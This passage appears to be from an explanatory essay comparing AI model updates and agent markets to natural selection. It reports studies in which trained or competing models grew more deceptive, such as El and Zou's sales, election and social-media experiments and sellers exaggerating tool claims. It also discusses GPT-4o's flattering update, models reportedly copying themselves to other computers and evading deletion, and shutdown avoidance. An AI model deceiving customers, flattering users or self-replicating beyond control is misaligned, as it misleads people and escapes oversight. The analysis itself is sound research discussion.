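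OpenAI's choice of HH, by contrast, was selection among variants. Several versions with different weights competed, and the winner went from a small share of the traffic to nearly all of it within about a day. It spread this quickly, rather than over hundreds of generations, because OpenAI used a rule like that of AIDE², under which the best candidate replaces all the others. But selection was not cumulative, since HH was gone before OpenAI could build another version on it.

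### Three mechanisms in one model

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao calculate how much inherited learning speeds up adaptation. Each individual in their model chooses action A or B. In every generation one action succeeds for everyone who chose it, and only those individuals have offspring. A lineage whose members all chose the same action would eventually die out, so the fastest-growing lineage divides its members between the two. If A succeeds in 60% of generations, a lineage grows fastest when its members choose A with probability 0.6.

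The comparison begins just after A's chance of success has risen from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already chooses A with probability 0.6, and the rest still choose it with probability 0.4. Lo and Zhao measure the growth the population loses through poor choices and simulate how long this loss takes to fall to 1% of its initial value.

| Mechanism | What changes in each generation | Long-run rate at which the loss shrinks | Generations until 1% of the loss remains |
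|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The better lineage's share of the population | 2Δ | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Also, the other lineage learns and closes a fraction λ of its gap | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Also, before learning, that lineage tries n altered versions of itself and keeps the best | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G | 6.2 |

Δ is the better lineage's initial advantage in growth per generation, about 0.081, measured as a difference between logarithms. In the simulations λ is 0.1, so learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap each time. An altered version closes a random share of the gap, up to half. The figure of 6.2 generations assumes only one altered version per generation. G is the average contribution of this search, also on a logarithmic scale.

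Learning beats pure selection in the long run when λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), which is 7.8% here. Below that level, learning can do harm. With a λ of 0.01, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations, compared with 145 without learning, because slow learning weakens selection by making the lineages more alike and doesn't improve behaviour fast enough to compensate. With a λ of 0.9, the population needs only two generations.

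Adding search always speeds up adaptation per generation, but the benefit soon levels off. Trying five altered versions instead of one cuts the time from 6.2 generations to 4.1, but trying twenty cuts it only to about 3.7, because no version can close more than half the gap. If each version adds 5% to the resources a generation needs, trying five uses the fewest resources overall. If versions must run one after another, each added version also makes the generation longer.

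Cursor's loops are closest to the Lamarckian mechanism. OpenAI's comparison of many candidate versions resembles the search in the agent-directed mechanism, but people decided how many versions to make, whereas Lo and Zhao's agents decide for themselves. Cursor has moved slightly in that direction. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes researchers who start training runs through a messaging program and leave fleets of agents to look after the runs.

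All these rates assume that learning and search aim at the right behaviour. Lo and Zhao also examine an evaluator with a mistaken target. The agent approaches that target just as fast as it would approach the correct one, and trying more versions gets it there sooner. Its performance as measured by the evaluator keeps improving, but its real performance stays below the best by an amount that depends on how far the target is from the correct one.

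Natural selection can still correct the population in this model, because the number of offspring depends on real success and a few individuals have the right behaviour from the start. But a small error takes a long time to correct. If the evaluator's target is 0.55 instead of 0.6, the better lineage has an advantage of only about 0.5% per generation. Starting as one individual in 10,000, it needs about 1,800 generations to become as common as the other.

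A developer that keeps only one version in service has no better lineage to return to unless it has saved an older model. OpenAI could restore GG, but GG had the same fault. The evaluator may not be independent either. According to Robinson, Cursor makes smaller models from Composer 2.5 that judge and reward new models during training. If Composer 2.5 fails to detect some kind of mistake, the smaller models may also fail to detect it, and more training would not reveal it.

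### Generations and lineages per year

The loops differ by a factor of about a thousand in how often they produce a new version.

| System | Time between versions | Versions per year at that pace | What passes to the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | 4,380 to 5,840 | Weights |
| Cursor Composer | About five hours | About 1,750 | Weights, until a new model starts from another checkpoint |
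| Meta's AI characters | About a month | About 11 | Mostly training data |
| GPT-4o | Two to three months | About five | Mostly training data and methods |

Cursor's two figures are upper limits, reached only if it keeps up its fastest pace all year and every update passes the tests. Each update still counts as a generation, because each checkpoint comes from a particular earlier one and inherits its weights. At 12 to 16 updates a day, Tab goes through about twice as many generations as the bacteria in Lenski's experiment do in the same time. Eighty years at that pace would produce 350,000 to 470,000 generations, between a third and a half of Hendrycks's million.

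But each flask of bacteria contains millions of competing lineages, while Tab, as Cursor describes it, is a single lineage. The four systems in the table come from three developers, and each system normally has one main version in service at a time. Only Cursor's two systems clearly pass weights from one update to the next. Other developers may run similar loops without describing them, but each developer would add perhaps one or two lineages.

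Selection among live versions happens far less often than updates. A comparison that lasts a week, like Meta's, allows at most 52 successive rounds a year, and Meta managed about eleven. A developer could test more versions at once, but each would get less traffic, so small differences would take longer to detect.

The fast turnover of instances speeds up these loops in two ways. First, sessions are short, so users' reactions arrive quickly. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, though Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks. Second, most instances of an old version end soon after it is replaced, so a change in the weights can reach hundreds of millions of people in about a day, whether or not it is an improvement.

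## Markets and developers as the selecting force

Developers decide which version of a model to offer, but customers can refuse it. If an online shop's agent annoys shoppers, the shop can switch to a rival developer's agent, and other companies may imitate the one it chose. Hendrycks expects such competition to shape AI agents as natural selection shapes animals. That requires customers' choices to affect which agents are copied as well as which are used.

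### When a sale leads to copies

Suppose two companies sell customer-service agents to shops. Agent A solves 80% of customers' problems, agent B solves 70%, and A sells better. This is selection only if A sells better because of something in its own prompt, scaffold or weights, and its sales lead to more agents with the same trait. Each new shop that installs A adds a copy, so A's share of the market can rise in a single generation. Further improvements can build on A only if someone makes the next version from it.

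The pace depends on how often shops change agents, not on how many chats the agents handle. Let c be the fraction of shops that reconsider their agent each month. Suppose these shops mostly follow what others use but favour A by a factor of 1 + a. While A is rare, its monthly selection coefficient is then

s ≈ ca

If 5% of shops reconsider each month and a is 20%, s is about 1%, and A needs about 39 years to go from 1% of the market to half. If every shop reconsiders each month, A needs about two years. If only 5% reconsider each month, but those shops compare the two agents and always choose the better one, A needs about 13 months.

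### What weakens the link

A company can win customers by selling an agent below cost, but someone who copies the agent's prompt doesn't inherit the discount. Brands and default settings can also win customers without being passed on to copies. If an agent sells 20% better than its rivals and nine-tenths of that advantage comes from the company's name, a rival that copies its prompt gains only about 2% in sales. But price can also reflect a heritable trait, since a prompt that leads to shorter answers makes an agent cheaper to run.

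A better base model can hide the quality of everything built on it. If a company moves its agent to a stronger model, that agent may overtake a competitor that has a better scaffold. Developers may also choose the new model for their customers, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT. The old model's traits can then disappear from most conversations within days, whether or not users liked them.

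What replaces a failed product also matters. If the company drops B and makes an altered copy of A, B's failure gives A another descendant. If it designs a new agent from scratch, A gains at most some customers. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that most products descend from earlier ones. But companies also borrow from rivals and from products that are not direct ancestors, and AI developers may do so especially freely when they publish their models. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more these lines of descent mix, the less effect natural selection has.

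When companies borrow from each other's agents, selection among the agents' parts can speed up, even if selection among whole agents weakens. If every company copies one agent's method of checking orders, that method takes over the market while all the rival agents survive, so sales figures for the agents would show no winner.

Usage figures can also suggest very different speeds of change. In Zarzycki's census, CLAUDE.md quickly lost its lead among new instruction files, mostly through a change of file name. If two variants had been competing, a shift that fast would have required the winner to have an advantage of about 24% a month. Downloads from Hugging Face change much more slowly, and many old models there remain popular. Neither figure tracks individual users from one agent to the next, so neither shows why they switched or how long they stayed.

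### Selection on a trait without a price

The market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues removed most of these complications. Its agents had no brands and all ran on one model, and altered copies of profitable agents always replaced bankrupt ones. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent earned 100 units for any answer and paid one unit per token. An agent that used 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and ran out of its initial 1,000 units in the fifth round. An agent that used 160 tokens, the final average, would have survived until the seventeenth.

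Accuracy collapsed even though it had no effect on an agent's income. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and the number of tokens was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the populations with random replacement, so the correlation didn't depend on selection. Longer answers gave the model room to work through the arithmetic.

The selection term of the Price equation shows how such a link affects an unpriced trait. Let x be the number of tokens and y the accuracy. If fitness w changes in a straight line with x, and y affects it only through this link, then

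Cov(w, x) = b Var(x) and Cov(w, y) = b Cov(x, y)

where b is the slope and Var(x) is the variance of x. Measured in standard deviations, selection on accuracy is therefore r times as strong as selection on tokens, where r is their correlation. With an r of 0.82, it is about four-fifths as strong, although nobody pays for either good or bad answers. How much the next generation changes then depends on how much of each trait it inherits.

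Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew the payment rule, so the collapse did not require a plan to deceive anyone. Pilgrim and colleagues expect inaccurate agents to do worse where customers check the work. But customers often can't or don't check answers, and most real systems limit or charge for tokens. The online shop would soon notice an agent that lost orders but might miss one that gave slightly worse advice more cheaply.

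### Moloch's Bargain

Competition could also reward deception directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win customers, votes and attention, and measured how the models' honesty changed. They use the title to mean competitive success that reduces a model's alignment, meaning how well it behaves by the standards people set for it.

The experiment used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. The models were instructed to stay truthful. For every product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people with different personalities, simulated by GPT-4o mini, chose between them.

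El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before producing them. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of both versions. Training used adapters and made one pass through the data. Finally, they tested the trained models against the originals on 1,024 new examples of each task and used GPT-4o to check the texts for harmful content.

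The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than the original.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | False or misleading texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
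| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Both models also produced more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another gave a death toll of 80 for a bombing, while the news article gave at least 78.

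The relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones. El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. The two figures also come from different training methods. The 6.3% is a gain of 6.3 percentage points in win rate, and the method that produced it raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

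Qwen's social media posts are stronger evidence, because about 32 more of every 1,024 were false. But Qwen's sales pitches became less truthful while barely increasing sales, and Llama won more attention on social media while spreading less disinformation. So success and deception often rose together, but one could rise without the other.

The size of Qwen's increase also suggests that training did more than copy false posts. If 1.66% of posts are false and the simulated readers choose between two, at most about 3.3% of the winning posts can be false, even if a false post always beats a true one. After training, the rate was 4.79%. The training and test articles differed, so this is not proof, but Qwen probably learned a more general habit, such as adding vivid details. A market could then make deception more common even if customers rewarded only the vividness.

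Real people shared some of the simulated customers' preferences. When asked which product description would make them more likely to buy, they chose the Llama sales model's over the original model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). They didn't buy anything, so they had no chance to be disappointed, return the product or leave a bad review.

El and Zou's experiment covers only a small part of how selection works in a market. Pairs of texts by the same model competed, the winners became training data, and each training method produced one successor per original model. No company went out of business and no rival copied a successful model. For these changes to build up in a real market, the trained model would have to win business because of its persuasive writing, and the next model would have to inherit that persuasiveness through its weights or training data. Companies that retrain models on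 data from live use already have a way to pass such changes on. The single round of training doesn't show whether deception would keep rising over many rounds or level off once customers became suspicious.

### Later experiments with selling agents

Later experiments found that agents can drift towards deception without any training. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a market in which selling agents described data tools for Amazon and Instagram to buying agents. The sellers' only instruction was to get chosen more often. Tang and colleagues ran every tool on every question, so they knew which of the sellers' claims were true.

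With all five commercial models tested, sellers kept adding claims about the data their tools could provide, including some about data that a tool returned less than half the time. Nothing in the market stopped this. The number of claims that contradicted the sellers' own evidence differed about tenfold between models, so the choice of base model matters a great deal. If sellers switched to the models that exaggerated most successfully, selection would add to the exaggeration that each model already produces by rewriting.

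Deception also appeared in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), in which agents bargained with incomplete information. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) summarises related work in which agents became less honest when honesty wasn't rewarded. It proposes changing a marketplace's incentives, since the marketplace usually can't change the sellers' models.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested one such change by adding warrants, which sellers use to back their claims, to a system of reputation scores. Deception fell almost to zero when sellers faced higher fees or debts, but during price wars it was about as common as with reputation scores alone. The direction of pressure therefore depends on both the market's rules and how competitive it is.

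### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Simulated markets like these can meet Lewontin's conditions and still differ greatly from a population of wild animals. Boudry and Friederich describe the difference using Godfrey-Smith's framework, which treats natural selection as a matter of degree. A population can be close to the standard biological case in some respects and far from it in others.

| Respect | Strongly Darwinian population | Deployed agents |
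|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of inheritance | Nearly exact copying with occasional errors | Exact for copied files and weights, loose for rewritten prompts and new designs |
| Cause of success | Mostly the individual's own features | Also brands, prices and default settings |
| Effect of small changes | Usually small, so improvement can be gradual | Anything from no effect to a broken program |
| Division of labour in reproduction | Separate body cells and germ line | Instances do the work, while stored weights and shared files have descendants |
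| Sources of inherited traits | One or two parents | Also rivals, older products and published research |

Boudry and Friederich put more weight on whether an intelligent agent directs the process than on any of these other respects. Engineers can foresee some effects of a change and decide which versions to keep. Lewontin's conditions allow both. But Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts with this broad definition of selection and then predicts the selfishness that comes from a narrower kind, in which nobody chooses the winners.

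Dogs have undergone plenty of selection, and many breeds have become gentle because people stopped aggressive dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call an animal domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and they put present AI systems in the same category. Developers decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing and copying itself. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and could select military AI for its ability to kill.

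Their account already allows human choice to have unintended effects. Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders pursue a goal, from unconscious selection, in which they keep the animals they like. Similarly, a user who prefers a flattering answer may not want a more flattering model. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o more flattering partly because of such preferences, even though people still controlled how models were reproduced.

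Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can favour safety when customers, regulators and courts demand it. Aviation became safer partly because passengers avoid airlines with bad records and crashes lead to investigations and lawsuits. Nuclear power also became safer despite early fears that competition would erode standards. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has many more uses and engineers understand less of how it works.

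Fast turnover further weakens the comparison with aviation. An aircraft design stays in service for decades, so investigators have time to find a fault and require repairs. A model may be replaced within months, and its successor may have different faults. Fast replacement also lets a developer withdraw a bad model quickly, but only after someone has noticed the fault.

Fast turnover gives less support to the idea that market competition will gradually build up a drive for self-preservation or power. Boudry and Friederich point out that each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it. The short lines of descent among deployed agents make this gradual change less likely, though a trait that people already like, such as flattery, can become common in a single release.

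### Breeders and ecosystems

Much of the disagreement in 2026 was about how long humans would keep control of AI systems' reproduction. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They expect both to become possible as AI develops. An early example of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a computer simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Some became parasites on others, although nobody had selected for that.

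In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepted the distinction but thought AI was further from the second scenario than Müller and colleagues suggested. For example, they described the Darwin Gödel Machine as moving toward that scenario, but in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Boudry counted it as a breeder scenario because people chose the programming tests that determine which agents reproduce.

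Müller and colleagues see a difference between breeding AI and breeding animals. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers have mostly selected traits that don't affect their control over an animal's reproduction, such as milk yield. But developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people or escape their control. Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control, because greater ability doesn't create a desire to escape. Chess programs have a very narrow task, however, and an agent with access to email and servers could do more damage even without wanting to escape.

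Writers also disagree about the effect of having many people copy and alter AI systems. Müller and colleagues argue that when users, hobbyists and competitors all modify published models, the result looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares the process to dog breeding, in which thousands of breeders shaped dogs without a central plan. He thinks AI systems are less likely to all develop the same dangerous trait if many people with different aims shape them.

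When many developers and customers choose agents independently, they can preserve variety in traits on which people's preferences differ. One company may want a cautious agent and another a bold one, and both kinds can survive. But if nearly all users prefer agents that agree with them, independent choices can push every product in the same direction, and having more people choose does little to prevent it.

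Müller and colleagues point out that a developer may select for obedience, but after release a platform favours whatever holds people's attention and criminals favour whatever gets past security filters. Boudry accepts that this can cause harm but blames human aims, as with tobacco companies that design cigarettes to be addictive. Blaming human aims rather than selection matters for deciding who is responsible, but matters less for predicting which traits will spread, because an engaging but dishonest agent can multiply either way.

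Boudry published a shorter version of his criticism in *PNAS* in July 2026, and Müller and colleagues replied that breeding can fail even while humans remain in control. Developers judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare disasters. If an agent passes 10,000 independent tests without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000 at 95% confidence, or about 300 failures in a million chats. Each new version also needs its own tests, so fast replacement leaves less time to find rare failures.

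In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders always judged animals and plants by outward traits, without understanding genes. But he and Friederich mention that in potato breeding, dormant genes sometimes became active again and made a new variety poisonous. A grower who tested only size and yield would have missed this.

The reply also mentions reports of models copying themselves to other computers, which Müller and colleagues regard as a possible route to an ecosystem scenario rather than a result of evolution. If such copies multiplied and varied without human help, their generation time would no longer depend on customers or release dates. Hendrycks's argument about speed would then apply to them much better than to today's agents. Attempts to delete them would also favour the copies hardest to find, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. For this reason, Müller and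 colleagues want central human control over AI reproduction to be complete.

Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus programs, rather than a catastrophe. The reply appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious harm. Boudry rejects this appeal because banning a technology can also be harmful. Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it.

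### Selection without a drive to survive

Eric Drexler, whose essay *The Resource Frame* Boudry cites in this dispute, questions whether an AI system is the right thing to compare with an organism. An animal must live long enough to reproduce, so evolution favours a drive for self-preservation. AI developers select parameters that do well on training tasks, designs that learn efficiently, and training methods that reliably produce useful models, but a system's own survival is not one of their goals.

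Training also differs from natural selection because it uses a model's errors to calculate how to change its weights. Even a bad intermediate version therefore helps produce the next one, whereas an animal that dies without offspring passes nothing on. Retraining on live use likewise preserves knowledge even if no single instance lasts.

A provider can start another instance of a model whenever someone needs one, so an instance that tried to avoid being shut down would not leave more copies of its weights by doing so. Fast turnover of instances therefore gives no reason to expect them to try to avoid shutdown, although Drexler notes that models can imitate goal-directed behaviour from the human writing in their training data.

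Drexler sees selection as dangerous, mainly because people will select systems that please them, and such systems will weaken human judgment. Social media programs that maximise engagement have already spread harmful content without having any goals of their own. The flattering version of GPT-4o and some of El and Zou's models fit this warning better than they fit the idea of machines struggling to survive.

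Drexler's point is weaker for scaffolds and finished products, which companies keep or drop as wholes. Suppose a coding agent organises a company's software in a way that other agents find hard to work with. The company may keep the agent because switching is expensive, and its maker may use the same design in the next version because few customers leave. The design would spread because it makes the agent hard to replace, even if the maker only meant to keep the code tidy and the agent had no drive to survive.
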